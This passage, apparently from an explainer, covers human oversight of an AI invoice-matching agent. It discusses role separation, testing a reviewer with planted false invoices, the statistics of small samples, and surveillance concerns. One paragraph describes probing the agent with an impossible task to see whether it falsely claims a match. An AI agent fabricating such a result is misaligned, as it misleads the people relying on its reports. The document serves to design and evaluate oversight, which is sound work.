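She spends ten minutes on each invoice that comes from a new supplier or has changed bank details. Before she sees the agent's recommendation, she phones the supplier on a number she found independently. This is a forcing function and also gives her evidence that doesn't come from the agent or the invoice.

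The company also separates roles. The buyer who ordered the goods can't approve the payment, because she wants her supplier paid. Whoever can change bank details can't release money. The reviewer's bonus doesn't depend on how many invoices she clears. Every month the reviewer also processes a few invoices without the agent, so that she doesn't forget how to match them.

This takes 11 hours a month, plus time for the practice, the morning checks and a random sample of the 700 small payments. The total is still far less than 50 hours.

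### What it means to catch 12 planted errors out of 20

The company doesn't yet know whether its reviewer catches mistakes. Airports test the staff who search X-ray images of baggage by inserting pictures of forbidden objects. The company can test its reviewer in a similar way by planting 20 false invoices over three months among the roughly 900 she receives. Some would repeat an earlier bill, and others would have a changed account number. The payment system has to block the false invoices even if she approves them.

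She catches 12 of the 20 errors, or 60%. But 20 errors are a small sample, and her true rate may be anywhere from about 36% to 81%, a range called the 95% confidence interval. If her true rate were 36%, she would have about one chance in 40 of catching 12 or more, and if it were 81%, she would have about the same chance of catching 12 or fewer.

The range is wide enough to affect whether the company should hire a second reviewer. Suppose that 1% of the 900 invoices contain a real error and that each error costs €4,000, so €36,000 is at stake every three months. At a catch rate of 81%, errors worth about €6,800 get through, and at 36%, errors worth about €23,000 do. A second reviewer who found half of the remaining errors would save about €3,400 at the higher catch rate and €11,500 at the lower one. If that reviewer costs €8,000, the company can't decide from this test, because hiring one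 would save money overall only at the lower rate.

If the reviewer had caught 120 of 200 planted errors, the range would narrow to about 53% to 67%, but planting that many at 20 every three months would take two and a half years. Planting them faster would distort the result, because people tend to be more alert when errors are common. Even 20 planted errors raise the share of faulty invoices from 1% to about 3%. A short test is still good at revealing very poor oversight. If the reviewer had caught only 2 of 20, the range would run from about 1% to 32%, and the company would know it couldn't rely on her review.

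The company can test the agent in a similar way by giving it a task it can't complete, such as matching an invoice to a deleted order. The agent should report that the order is missing. If it claims to have found a match, the company has learned not to trust its summaries.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to judge staff. They also mention Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to become less informative once people aim for it. A reviewer can leave an invoice open without reading it if her employer times her, or reject a few sound invoices if it counts her rejections. A test that uses planted errors is harder to cheat, unless she learns to recognise them.

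Small samples are another reason not to rank people. If a colleague caught 15 planted errors and the reviewer caught 12, the difference could easily be due to chance. The company would do better to tell staff about the test beforehand, combine the results for the whole team, and respond to missed errors with breaks, lighter workloads or more training. If the reviewer missed eight errors because she was rushing to meet a deadline, a lighter workload would help her more than a warning in her personnel file.
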